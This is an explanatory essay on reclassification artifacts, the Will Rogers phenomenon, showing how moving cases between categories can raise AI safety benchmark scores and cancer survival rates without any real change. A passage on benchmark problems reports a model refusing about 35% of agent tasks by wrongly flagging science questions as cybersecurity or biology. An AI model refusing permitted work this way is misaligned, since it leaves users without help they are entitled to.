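# Reclassification artifacts: when safety metrics improve because cases were moved between categories

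## How moving cases between categories can raise every category's score

A reclassification artifact is a change in a reported metric that comes from a change in how people sort or count cases, while the cases stay the same. For example, a hospital might redraw the line between two stages of a disease, or a testing team might redraw the line between two types of harmful request. The published numbers then change, although no patient lives longer and no AI system answers differently. Sometimes the numbers go up in every category at once, which simple arithmetic can explain.

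Cancer researchers call the strict form of the effect stage migration, or the Will Rogers phenomenon. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues introduced the second name in a 1985 study of lung cancer. It refers to a joke, credited on thin evidence to the American humorist Will Rogers, that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California they raised the average intelligence of both states. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *When the Okies migrated to California, it raised the I.Q*, found similar quips dating back to 1939, four years after Rogers died. RNZ's *'It raises the IQ of both countries'* (2025) traces a New Zealand version to the Irish playwright Brendan Behan.

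Moving a case from one group to another raises both groups' averages when the case is below the average of the group it leaves and above the average of the group it joins. The average over all cases stays the same. This happens with patients in stage migration. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a paper on lung cancer surgery, describes two survival curves that both shift upward "with no patient having benefited".

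### Where an AI safety score comes from

To score an AI system's safety, testers send it a set of prompts, many of which a well-behaved system should decline or handle with care, and store its responses. A judge (a person, a written rule or another AI model) then classifies each response. The safe-response rate is the share of responses that the judge does not classify as unsafe.

Testers usually report a headline figure along with a separate category rate for each type of harm, such as privacy or weapons. The categories come from a harm taxonomy, a written scheme that defines types of harm and specifies which prompts or responses belong to each. Testers can calculate the headline figure in several ways. The pooled rate counts all cases together, regardless of category. The category average is the unweighted mean of the category rates, so a category with 50 prompts counts as much as one with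 5,000. The standardized rate combines the category rates using fixed weights, so testers can compare two periods on the same mix of categories.

A large public example is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a written standard that defines 12 hazard categories and gives guidelines for judging responses. A group of fine-tuned language models judges each system's responses to sets of prompts, and human raters check a small percentage of these judgments. Each system gets an overall grade and a grade for every hazard, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

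AI developers run their own safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its main measure is the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not help with the requested harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34%. Most of the gap came from one policy area, illegal substances.

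A safety score depends on the system's behaviour and on decisions people make about the test: which prompts to include, which category to put each one in, where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, and which cases to leave out of the count. Any of these decisions can change between two releases of the same benchmark. Most people would expect the choice of category to be the harmless one, since it changes neither the prompts nor the verdicts.

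### The rule

Suppose group A has n cases with a mean score of a, and group B has m cases with a mean score of b. Someone moves k cases with a mean score of x from A to B.

Before the move, the scores in A add up to na. The move takes kx out of that sum and leaves n − k cases behind, so the new mean of A is (na − kx)/(n − k). Subtracting the old mean gives:

change in A = k(a − x)/(n − k)

Group B started with a sum of mb, gains kx and now holds m + k cases. Its new mean is (mb + kx)/(m + k), and the same subtraction gives:

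change in B = k(x − b)/(m + k)

As long as A keeps at least one case, both denominators are positive, so A's score rises exactly when x is below a, and B's score rises exactly when x is above b. Both scores rise exactly when b < x < a, which means the moved cases are worse than the group they leave and better than the group they join.

Stander and Stander (2020), in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, illustrate this with six birds on an island. Three live in the north and weigh 1, 2 and 3 units, and three live in the south and weigh 4, 5 and 6. When the bird that weighs 4 flies north, the northern average rises from 2 to 2.5 and the southern average from 5 to 5.5, while the average over all six birds stays at 3.5. They also show that the averages can rise without any bird moving, which is the point that matters most for taxonomies. If a researcher raises the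 limit for "light" birds from 3.5 units to 4.5, the bird that weighs 4 joins the light group and both averages rise just as before.

The same effect can occur with more than two groups. Suppose a third group has three birds, weighing 7, 8 and 9. Moving the bird that weighs 4 from the second group to the first, and the bird that weighs 7 from the third to the second, raises all three averages, from 2, 5 and 8 to 2.5, 6 and 8.5. The average of all nine birds is still 5.

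Unlike a bird's weight, the score for a single response is usually either 1 or 0, so it can't fall between a group average of 70% and one of 95%. Moving one response from the better group to the worse one therefore can't raise both averages, because a safe response lowers the average of the group it leaves and an unsafe response lowers the average of the group it joins. For both to rise, a batch of cases has to move, and the batch's pass rate has to be between the two group averages. A taxonomy revision can move such a batch because a revised definition usually reclassifies a whole family of prompts together.

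Both scores can rise even when the categories are just different subjects, such as "fraud" and "privacy", rather than ordered levels like cancer stages. Suppose a system gives safe responses to 95% of fraud prompts and 70% of privacy prompts. If a revision moves a batch of identity-theft prompts, 80% of which received safe responses, from fraud to privacy, both categories improve because the batch's rate is below the fraud average and above the privacy average.

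### A thousand prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 600 categorized as "moderate" and 400 as "severe". The system being tested gives safe responses to 95% of the moderate prompts and 70% of the severe ones. The benchmark's owners then revise the taxonomy and move 100 prompts from moderate to severe. The system had given safe responses to 80 of those 100. The owners don't rerun the system or change the judge's verdict on any stored response.

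| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 570 of 600 safe (95%) | 490 of 500 safe (98%) |
| Severe | 280 of 400 safe (70%) | 360 of 500 safe (72%) |
| Pooled rate | 850 of 1,000 safe (85%) | 850 of 1,000 safe (85%) |
| Category average | 82.5% | 85% |
| Rate standardized to the old 60/40 mix | 85% | 87.6% |

The formulas give the same answer. The moderate category gains 100 × (95 − 80)/500, or 3 points, and the severe category gains 100 × (80 − 70)/500, or 2 points.

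A developer could now truthfully write that its system scores better in every category, and that the unsafe rate on moderate prompts fell from 5% to 2%, a cut of three fifths. But the number of unsafe responses in the severe category rose from 120 to 140, because the moved prompts brought 20 failures with them. The severe rate still improved because they also brought 80 safe responses.

The pooled rate stays the same because the revision changed neither the number of prompts nor the number of safe responses, but the category average rises by 2.5 points. Readers therefore see a change only if the owners publish the category average. By comparison, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's table was 1.67 points, and the company wrote a paragraph explaining it. A 2.5-point artifact would hide a real decline of 1.67 points, or make an unchanged model appear to improve by more than that.

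Error bars give little protection here. If someone treated the two moderate rates as independent samples, the step from 95% to 98% would be roughly 2.7 standard errors, well above the usual significance threshold of about 2. That test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap between two samples of the same kind, but it can't show whether the samples are of the same kind.

The total apparent gain, weighted by the categories' new sizes, depends on how many cases move and how far apart the two categories' scores were before the move. Multiplying each category's change in score by its number of cases after the move, then adding the two products, gives k(a − x) + k(x − b), which simplifies to k(a − b). The moved cases' own score, x, cancels out of the total and affects only how the gain is divided between the two categories. In the example, moving 100 prompts across a 25-point gap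 adds 2,500 points in total, or 2.5 points for each of the 1,000 prompts. A taxonomy whose categories differ sharply in difficulty, which many people would call a good taxonomy, therefore leaves the most room for this artifact.

The direction of the move also determines whether the scores rise or fall, and a team can cause either result without trying to make anyone look good. In the example, the owners widened their definition of "severe", which looks like greater caution, and both scores improved. If they had narrowed it again and moved the same 100 prompts back, both scores would have dropped, to 95% and 70%.

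Which way cases must move to raise both scores depends on the categories' safe-response rates, not their labels. A system does not always do worst on the gravest requests, because developers train hardest against some of them. On single-turn child safety prompts, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 99.90% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.67% for the model overall. When the graver category has the higher safe-response rate, both scores rise if prompts with rates between the two categories' averages are moved from the graver category to the other.

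### Why fixed weights do not help

The last row of the table shows that standardizing, the textbook remedy when the mix of cases has changed, makes the comparison more misleading here. The standardized rate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 85%, before the revision and 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 72, or 87.6%, after it. It rises by 2.6 points even though the pooled rate does not change.

The remedy comes from the study of death rates. A town full of pensioners has more deaths per thousand people than a town full of students, even if people of the same age die at the same rate in both. To compare the towns fairly, statisticians apply each town's age-specific death rates to one common age structure. This method assumes that age is defined the same way in both towns and that the definition doesn't change, which is so obvious that hardly anyone states it.

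Harm categories have no such anchor. After the revision, "moderate" covers a smaller and easier set of prompts than before, but the old weight of 60% belonged to the larger, harder set. Applying that weight to the new rate counts the easy prompts more heavily than their number warrants. Fixed weights can correct for a change in how many cases arrive in each category, but only if the categories mean the same thing on both dates.

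The same problem arises in comparisons made at a single point in time. Two laboratories could run the same prompts through the same system, draw the line between moderate and severe in different places, and publish different rates for both categories. *Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks*, which describes a method for comparing cancer survival between countries, states and districts, lists stage migration as a pitfall for this reason. When better imaging moves patients from early stages to late ones, survival looks better in both, but overall survival doesn't change.

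### Splitting the change in two

Since the pooled rate stays the same while the category rates rise, a change in the mix of cases must be offsetting those rises. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to measure this effect. As *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts, Kitagawa divided the difference between two overall rates into a part that comes from differences within the categories and a part that comes from differences in the mix.

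The symmetric version of the method treats the two dates alike. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives the full formula for a study of jobs. The within-category part is each category's change in rate times the average of its old and new shares of all cases, summed over all categories. The mix effect is each category's change in share times the average of its old and new rates, summed the same way. The two parts always add up to the change in the pooled rate.

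In the example, moderate prompts went from 60% to 50% of the total, an average share of 55%. Severe prompts went from 40% to 50%, an average of 45%. The sums are:

- Within categories: 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.65 + 0.90 = 2.55 points.
- Mix: −0.10 × 96.5 + 0.10 × 71 = −9.65 + 7.10 = −2.55 points.

The test seems to have become harder by 2.55 points because a larger share of it is now labeled "severe". This exactly cancels the 2.55 points by which the categories seem to have improved.

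The 2.55 is also the difference between two standardized rates. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026), a demographic paper that uses the same split, notes that the part within categories equals this difference when the average mix is the standard. With weights of 55% and 45%, the standardized rate rises from 83.75% to 86.30%, a gain of 2.55 points, which is halfway between the gain of 2.6 under the old weights and the gain of 2.5 under the new ones.

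Some analysts prefer a three-part version. It calculates the effect of the change in rates using the old shares (2.6 points) and the effect of the change in shares using the old rates (−2.5 points), then reports the remaining −0.1 points as an interaction. The symmetric version splits that remainder equally between the two effects. The choice makes no substantive difference here, because the parts add up to zero either way.

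The cancellation is characteristic of strict migration. When the prompts and verdicts stay the same, so does the number of safe responses, and the pooled rate cannot change. The mix effect must therefore fully offset the apparent gain from the category rates. If the system had actually improved to 98% and 72% on the original 600 and 400 prompts, the pooled rate would have risen to 87.6%, and the mix effect would have been zero.

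The same signature can appear without any reclassification. If a developer improved its system in the same month that testers replaced 100 moderate prompts with 100 new severe ones, the published table could be identical to the one above, and the split would again give 2.55 and −2.55. The gain would then be real, and the test would be harder. Distinguishing this from reclassification requires comparing the individual cases, because the category totals can be the same in both.

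Stage migration resembles Simpson's paradox but has a different cause. In Simpson's paradox, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it, a pattern in a whole population can appear, vanish or flip when the population is split into subgroups. The usual examples treat the subgroups as fixed and attribute the effect to their uneven mix, so the subgroup figures are often the ones to trust. In stage migration, the subgroup figures mislead because the subgroups themselves have changed between the two measurements.

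### Four changes that look alike

Besides strict migration, there are three common ways a safety score can rise with no change in the system, and people tend to confuse them. Strict migration doesn't change the pooled rate, but the other three can, as the same 1,000 prompts show.

| Change | What differs | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict migration | 100 prompts change category | 85% before, 85% after |
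| Moved line between pass and fail | 40 responses once judged unsafe now count as safe | 85% before, 89% after |
| Exclusion of cases | 50 failures leave the count as "ambiguous" | 85% before, 89.5% after |
| Changed set of test items | 100 prompts with 50 safe responses give way to 100 with 90 | 85% before, 89% after |

Moving the line between pass and fail changes the verdicts. Suppose the 40 responses in the table are partial answers, which neither plainly refuse a request nor fully carry it out. If the judge used to rate them unsafe and now rates them safe, the number of safe responses rises from 850 to 890. The pooled rate does not correct for this, because it is calculated from the verdicts. Moving the line the other way can suddenly make a system look worse.

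Something similar happened with capability tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, which passes some requests to an older model when its safeguards are triggered. One set included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI was right to publish both, because readers can see how much the score depends on the counting rule.

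Moving the line between safe and unsafe can also produce migration as a side effect, if the testers report how bad the responses are as well as how many fail. Suppose the judge gives each response a severity score from 0 to 10, and the 850 safe responses average 1 while the 150 unsafe ones average 8. The judge then becomes stricter and reclassifies 50 borderline responses, each with a severity of 4, from safe to unsafe. Average severity falls from 1 to about 0.8 among the safe responses and from 8 to 7 among the unsafe ones. The stricter standard makes both groups look milder but lowers the safe-response rate from 85% to 80%, even though the responses themselves have not changed.

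Exclusion leaves every verdict unchanged but removes some cases from the denominator. If 850 of 1,000 responses are safe and the evaluators set aside 50 of the failures as ambiguous, the safe rate rises from 85% to 89.5%, because the same 850 safe responses are now divided by 950. Exclusion raises the rate whenever the excluded cases did worse than the rest. It may be justified, since a prompt that no two raters can agree on provides little information. But it assumes that the excluded cases would have turned out about as well as the others. Counting all 50 as unsafe gives 85% and counting them all as safe gives 90%, so the published 89.5% is near the top of the possible range.

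The share of missing cases can be large. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. One of their comparisons with other models used only "untouched" tasks. The refused tasks were not a random sample, because the model had flagged science questions as touching on cybersecurity or biology. A score on the remaining tasks may be accurate for those tasks, but it doesn't measure performance on the full exam.

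Changing the test items goes one step further, because the cases themselves differ. This falls outside the definition of a reclassification artifact, which requires the same cases on both sides of the comparison, but it often accompanies a new taxonomy and the result looks the same from outside. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) illustrates how much the selection of items can matter. The study measured how evenly model performance was spread across the subject areas of 19 language model benchmarks, then pruned the overrepresented areas. The overall score shifted substantially on benchmarks with uneven performance and held fairly steady on the others.

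If a system does equally well in every category, a − b is zero, and moving a representative batch of prompts from one category to the other does not change their scores. Uneven performance, which is normal in safety testing, allows both migration and item changes to shift scores.

The pooled rate distinguishes strict migration from the other three changes, but not those three from one another. In the table, all three end near 89%, as would a system that had actually learned to handle 40 more prompts. To tell them apart, we also need to know whether the list of prompts and the number of counted cases stayed the same, and whether the judge still gives the same verdict on the same stored response.

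Real revisions tend to combine several changes. In the 2026 system card, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test of influence operations, in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into coordinated deception. The new version has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, including subtler requests that pass for ordinary work, such as editing copy or sorting posts. Anthropic also changed the grading to count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful. Both changes probably make the test stricter, but only a rerun could show by how much.

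Several tables in the same document have a note that results for earlier models differ from earlier system cards "due to routine evaluation updates". Anthropic probably scored the older models again on the updated tests, in which case the rows within one table are fair to compare. But if a reader compares a figure from last year's card with one from this year's, the difference could come from the model, the prompts, the judge or the categories, and the note doesn't specify which.

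## Lung and breast cancer: better scans and new staging rules

Doctors give a cancer a stage to describe how far it has spread, from 1 (a tumour confined to one place) to 4 (a cancer that has reached distant parts of the body). For most cancers they use the TNM system, which records the extent of the tumour (T), whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes (N) and whether it has formed metastases, or new growths elsewhere (M). They then convert those findings into a stage using the rules in a published manual. Doctors use the stage to choose a treatment, and researchers use it to compare similar patients, for instance to check whether stage 2 patients live longer now than they did 20 years ago.

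A patient's cancer stage can change without any change in the disease. This happens when a better scan reveals more of the disease, as in lung cancer in the 1970s, or when a committee rewrites the staging manual, as one did for breast cancer in 2002.

### Lung cancer before and after the new scans

*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The 1977 patients had higher six-month survival rates, both overall and within each of the three main TNM stages. Anyone looking only at those rates would have concluded that treatment had improved for everyone.

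But the 1977 patients had also undergone many new imaging procedures, which revealed metastases that caused no symptoms. Doctors in the 1950s would have missed these metastases and put the patients in an early stage instead of a late one. These patients did worse than the rest of the early-stage group but better than people with obvious metastases, so moving them to the late-stage group raised both groups' survival rates.

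Feinstein and colleagues sorted both cohorts again by symptoms alone to check whether anything had really improved. A new scanner can find a hidden growth, but it doesn't change whether the patient has lost weight or is short of breath. Sorted this way, the two cohorts had similar survival rates. That is good evidence against a large improvement in treatment, at least over six months, though a therapy that helped only patients who lived for years would not have shown up.

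In 1990 D. G. Pfister, Feinstein and two colleagues isolated the effect of the new data by staging the same lung cancer patients twice, once from the older kinds of diagnostic data and once from everything available (described in Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999, *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*). This double scoring rules out treatment as an explanation because every patient appears on both sides of the comparison.

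| Stage | Six-month survival, old data only | Six-month survival, all data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 89% |
| 2 | 61% | 62% |
| 3 | 39% | 44% |

In this three-stage system, 15% of patients moved from stages 1 and 2 into stage 3. When the researchers tried a system with five stages, 25% moved. Six-month survival rose from 83% to 89% in stage 1, from 62% to 67% in stage 2, from 52% to 57% in stage 3A and from 37% to 45% in stage 3B. Median survival in stage 1 rose from 31.6 months to 46.9 months, with no change in how long any individual patient lived.

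Testa and colleagues conclude that more detailed staging makes the problem worse, because patients can be reclassified across each added boundary. The same should hold for a harm taxonomy. Splitting 3 broad categories into 12 narrow ones gives readers more detail but also creates many more borderline cases that could be reclassified in the next revision.

### Starting the clock earlier

Migration can't raise the pooled rate, so something else must explain why the 1977 patients did better overall.

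Feinstein and colleagues identified a "zero-time shift", a change in the moment from which researchers start counting survival, such as the diagnosis or the first treatment. If doctors find a cancer sooner, measured survival is longer even if the date of death stays the same. When the researchers staged both cohorts using only the old kinds of diagnostic data, without the new scans, the 1977 patients still had a more favourable starting point.

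*Cancer Patient Survival* (1987), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, describes a hypothetical cancer that always kills ten years after it begins. In 1950 most patients are diagnosed when symptoms appear in the sixth year and die about four years later, so few count as five-year survivors. In 1960 a campaign for regular checkups moves the typical diagnosis to the fourth year. Patients still die in the tenth year, but that is now six years after diagnosis, so most count as five-year survivors. The five-year survival rate could rise from close to zero to close to 100% even though no one lives longer.

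The pooled survival rate rises here because starting the clock earlier changes individual patients' results from "died within five years" to "alive at five years". In a benchmark, this zero-time shift would be more like moving the line between pass and fail than moving prompts between categories.

Statisticians can partly correct for earlier diagnosis, which starts the survival clock sooner, by publishing survival rates for each stage. Two patients at the same stage should be at roughly the same point in the disease, whenever they were diagnosed. But as GAO points out, stage migration can distort these rates. Migration doesn't affect the pooled rate, though earlier diagnosis can still inflate it. Sorting patients by symptoms helped because it addressed both problems.

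On the day of publication, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that the apparent gains might be "statistical mirages" that arose because doctors spotted the disease sooner and followed patients for longer. This was a good summary, but it left out migration, which is hard to fit into a two-sentence news item.

Cancer treatment had still made some progress. GAO examined 12 common cancers from 1950 to 1982, comparing survival rates with trends in new cases and deaths and interviewing groups of specialists about changes in detection and treatment. It found that patients were living longer with all but one of the 12 cancers, though often by less than the published rates suggested. Besides stage migration and the effect of counting survival from an earlier diagnosis, it warned that screening adds slow-growing tumours that might never have caused symptoms, and that people who volunteer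 for screening tend to be healthier to begin with. Both change which patients are counted, much as new test items change a benchmark. GAO recommended that the government's annual cancer statistics describe such biases, and the health department agreed.

### Breast cancer under two editions of the manual

Doctors learn something new about a patient from a new scan, but a new edition of the staging manual can move thousands of patients to different stages without any new information about them.

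The American Joint Committee on Cancer published the fifth edition of its manual in 1997 and the sixth in 2002. G. H. Tan and colleagues (2015) classified the same 3,147 breast cancer patients under both. Stander and Stander reproduce the transition table, which shows how many patients moved from each old stage to each new one.

| Stage in the fifth edition | New stage 1 | New stage 2 | New stage 3 | New stage 4 | Total |
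|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 706 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 706 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,230 | 323 | 0 | 1,553 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 511 | 20 | 531 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 337 | 357 |
| Total | 706 | 1,230 | 854 | 357 | 3,147 |

Nobody left stage 1, because its definition was the same in both editions. The 323 patients who moved from stage 2 to stage 3 had cancer in four or more lymph nodes under the arm. The 20 who moved from stage 4 to stage 3 had cancer in the nodes above the collarbone and no other distant spread. Twenty of the more severely affected stage 3 patients moved up to stage 4.

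These are the five-year survival rates under each edition. The last row combines the stage rates with the patient counts.

| Stage | Fifth edition | Sixth edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| All patients | 72.8% | 72.8% |

The survival rate of the 323 patients who moved from stage 2 to stage 3 isn't in the table, but it can be calculated. Under the fifth edition, 82.9% of the 1,553 stage 2 patients survived, or about 1,287 people. Of the 1,230 who stayed in stage 2, 86.1% survived, or about 1,059. The other 228 survivors were among the 323 who moved, a survival rate of about 71%. That is below the old stage 2 average and well above the old stage 3 average, so moving these patients raised the average in both stages. The head counts are approximate because five-year rates are usually estimates that allow for patients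 with incomplete follow-up.

Adding the 323 patients to the old stage 3 group would raise its five-year survival rate from 50.6% to about 58.2%. The exchange with stage 4 accounts for the rest of the rise to 59.0%. Stage 4 lost 20 patients and gained 20, so it stayed at 357, but its survivors fell from about 51 to about 45. The patients who left therefore included about six more survivors than those who replaced them. That means at least six of the 20 who left, or nearly a third, lived five years, about twice the stage 4 average. Stage 4 survival fell because the new edition replaced some patients with sicker ones, not because care had deteriorated.

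An 8.4-point gain in five-year survival would be a major advance if a drug had produced it, and the usual statistical checks would not have revealed a problem. Both new rates lie above the confidence intervals for the old ones, which ran from 80.9% to 84.9% in stage 2 and from 46.2% to 54.9% in stage 3. Fixed weights don't correct the error either, because applying the new stage rates to the old mix of stages gives 75.6%, an apparent gain of 2.8 points for patients whose survival didn't change.

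A new trial staged under the sixth edition would have this advantage in any comparison with historical results staged under the fifth. Stander and Stander use the transition table to correct for it statistically, but making such a table requires records detailed enough to stage each patient under both editions. A hospital that had kept only the final stage, and not the number of affected nodes, could not have made one.

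Other revisions move patients in both directions. The eighth edition added tumour grade, hormone receptors and the protein HER2 to the older anatomical criteria for breast cancer. Nittala, Mundra and colleagues (2021), in *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, restaged 300 patients from one Mississippi hospital and found that 47% moved up, 15% moved down and 38% stayed in the same stage. Among Black patients, five-year survival rose from 59.8% to 74.0% in stage 3B and from 48.8% to 68.1% in stage 3C, but fell from 96.9% to 83.3% in stage 2B. Among White patients, it fell from 73.3% to 58.3% in stage 2A.

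Nittala and colleagues summarize the results for Black patients as better survival stage by stage, which is true for the later stages but not for stages 1A and 2B. Many of the groups had fewer than 20 patients, so I wouldn't rely on any single figure. The broader pattern is more useful because it shows that when a revision moves most of the cases, and in both directions, nobody can predict which categories' rates will rise just from knowing that there was a revision.

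### Why revise the manual at all

The obvious reason to accept this trouble is that the new categories may be better. In cancer staging, "better" has a fairly clear meaning, because a stage should help doctors predict how long a patient is likely to live.

Reid, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2011), in *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*, tested this on 202 patients who had surgery in South Wales between 1998 and 2010. The sixth edition of the TNM rules recorded only whether the cancer had reached any lymph nodes, so all 110 patients with affected nodes were in one group. The seventh edition divided them by the number of affected nodes: 56 had one or two, 35 had three to six, and 19 had more than six.

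The new rules changed the stage of 24 patients, or 11.9%. Twenty moved from stage 2 to stage 1, and four moved from stage 2 to stage 3. Five-year survival rose from 46.3% to 50.7% in stage 2 but fell from 78.3% to 62.2% in stage 1. Someone who looked only at stage 1 would have thought that care for early cancers had become much worse. The 20 patients who joined stage 1 had a survival rate of about 44%, slightly below the stage 2 average and far below the stage 1 average. The four who moved to stage 3 all appear to have died within five years, and their removal accounts for most of the gain in stage 2.

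Reid and colleagues nevertheless judged the seventh edition the better predictor. On a standard test of how well a grouping separates patients by survival, its node categories scored 37.5, up from 21.5, and its stage groups scored 50.5, up from 36.6. Some of that increase comes from having more groups. But when they put the old and new classifications into one statistical model, only the new edition's "prognostic groups", which also include tumour grade, predicted survival independently of the rest. The risk of death in group 3C was about 13 times the risk in group 1A.

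Not all the evidence favors the new edition. Under it, the gap in survival between the broad stages 1 and 2 shrank from 32 points to less than 12, which is odd for a system meant to tell patients apart. The evidence in its favor comes from the node counts and the finer groups, in a fairly small set of patients.

If the new staging is right, however, it would be more useful to the next patient, but the old survival rates would still be the wrong baseline for comparison. Reid and colleagues accept both points, and ask that every clinical trial state which edition it used. They also report that British pathologists doubted the evidence behind the later rules for bowel cancer, so in 2011 the UK was still staging it under the fifth edition, more than a decade after its release. This kept the figures comparable over time, but risked missing any real improvement in the rules.

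### When looking harder is the treatment

In the breast and oesophageal studies, the researchers knew that the rules had changed. Migration is easier to miss when the written rules stay the same but people start looking more closely, and easiest to miss when a study is evaluating the closer looking itself.

When surgeons remove a lung tumour, they also take out lymph nodes for a pathologist to examine. Under Standard 5.8 of the Commission on Cancer, which accredits hospital cancer programs in the United States, surgeons must sample nodes from at least three locations in the middle of the chest and at least one near the root of the lung. Hospitals must meet the standard in at least 80% of operations that aim to cure the patient.

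Much of the support for such thresholds came from registry studies in which patients with more examined nodes lived longer. One study followed 16,800 patients whose nodes had appeared free of cancer, and found that survival rose with the number of nodes examined, up to somewhere between 11 and 16. In *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a group of surgeons argue that such results are to be expected even if examining more nodes helps nobody. A pathologist who examines more nodes finds hidden cancer in more patients and moves them from the "node-negative" group to the "node-positive" one, which raises the survival rate of both groups. Stage migration, the surgeons write, "will generate exactly the association that is used to justify the metric". The researchers who conducted the 16,800-patient study had themselves attributed the association to fewer staging errors.

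Stage migration can bias comparisons by stage even in randomized trials. Testa and colleagues point out that if one treatment involves a more thorough search for metastases than the other, doctors will stage the two arms with different accuracy. Randomization makes the arms comparable as a whole, but patients classed as stage 2 in one arm may still differ from those classed as stage 2 in the other. They cite five-year survival for stage 1B lung cancer of 38% among patients staged before surgery and 57% among those staged from surgical findings. Patients who have surgery also tend to be healthier, so migration probably explains only part of that gap.

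A better test of the lung standard is to compare the survival of all patients, whatever their stage. The results so far are mixed. In a Mayo Clinic series of 654 early cancers, surgeons found unexpected node disease in 21.3% of patients whose operations met the standard and 12.5% of those whose operations did not, but overall survival did not differ significantly. A Danish study of 6,615 operations also found no survival difference associated with following a similar guideline. But in a Polish series of 3,215 patients, survival was worse after inadequate staging, and a large study of US veterans found longer survival without recurrence when surgeons sampled the required locations.

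The studies that found no difference aren't decisive, because leading hospitals examine nodes fairly well even in operations that fall short of the standard. Careful staging could also plausibly save lives, because patients with newly discovered node disease can get drug treatment after surgery. But in one large cancer centre, meeting the standard led to more such discoveries without a significant increase in drug treatment. Nationally, only 54.9% of 37,571 patients with stage 2 to 3A disease received drug treatment after surgery.

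*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, written by surgeons, still supports the standard as a minimum for hospitals, because patients need an accurate stage whether or not the survival benefit is real. It objects to treating that benefit as established in early-stage disease and to ranking individual surgeons by their compliance. It suggests checking whether the patients whose stage went up, and who then received drug treatment, lived longer as a result. The writers know of no published analysis that has done this.

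## Prostate cancer: the same biopsies graded twice

Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, gradually began giving higher scores to the same kind of prostate tumour under the same written rules. Patients therefore moved between categories without any documented change like the new scanner, manual edition or surgical standard that shifted the lung and breast cancer figures.

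Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues (2005) measured the effect in *Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon*, published in the Journal of the National Cancer Institute. They had a pathologist rescore a large set of old biopsy slides, then calculated death rates under both sets of scores. Both sets cover the same patients, as in the lung cancer study that staged each patient twice, but here the second scoring used no new information, only the original slides.

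### How a tumour gets its score

The Gleason score describes how abnormal a prostate tumour looks. It's named after Gleason, the pathologist for a group of American treatment trials that began in the 1960s. According to *Current grading of prostate cancer*, the arrangement of the cells mattered more for a patient's prospects than how the individual cells looked or how many were dividing. Gleason sorted these arrangements into five patterns, from 1 (neat, densely packed glands) to 5 (few or no recognizable glands).

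Many tumours contain more than one pattern, so the pathologist adds the numbers of the two most common patterns. A tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 7. If the pathologist sees only one pattern, its number counts twice, so a tumour that is all pattern 3 scores 6. Scores can range from 2 to 10.

Researchers use the Gleason score much as they use a cancer stage, which depends partly on things people can count, such as affected lymph nodes. But the score depends on what one person sees in a piece of tissue.

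### Same men, same deaths

The researchers used Connecticut's cancer registry to find 1,858 men aged 75 or under who were diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1990 and 1992. An experienced pathologist re-read their slides between 2002 and 2004. According to Urology Times' *Improved PCa outcomes may be statistical artifact*, the pathologist didn't know the original scores, the men's clinical details or what had happened to them. Knowing that a man had died might have led the pathologist to judge his tumour more dangerous.

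The referee gave 1,028 slides (55%) a higher score than before, 251 (14%) a lower score and 579 (31%) the same score. The mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.8, and no slides still had a score of 2 or 3.

The upgrades were also large, averaging at least about 1.8 points. An average rise of 0.85 points over 1,858 slides is a net gain of about 1,580 points. The 251 downgrades each removed at least one point, so the 1,028 upgrades must have added at least about 1,830. One would expect upgrades of this size if the referee often saw pattern 3 where an earlier pathologist had seen pattern 2, because a tumour with a single pattern then goes from 2 + 2 to 3 + 3.

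By the end of the follow-up, 308 of the men had died of prostate cancer. The new scores couldn't change that number or how long anyone had lived, yet survival looked better at every score. The death rate standardized for Gleason score fell from 2.08 to 1.50 per 100 person-years (ten men followed for ten years make 100 person-years). *Improved survival rate after prostate cancer treatment may reflect a statistical artifact*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, puts the apparent improvement at 28%. A real improvement of that size would have meant about 86 fewer deaths.

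### What happened at score 6

Score 6 shows how this worked, because its share of the men grew from about a quarter to well over two fifths, a larger increase than could have gone unnoticed anywhere else on the scale.

| | Original scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Men with score 6 | 454 | 814 |
| Prostate cancer deaths among them | 53 | 74 |
| Share who died of prostate cancer | 11.7% | 9.1% |
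| Men with any other score | 1,404 | 1,044 |
| Prostate cancer deaths among them | 255 | 234 |
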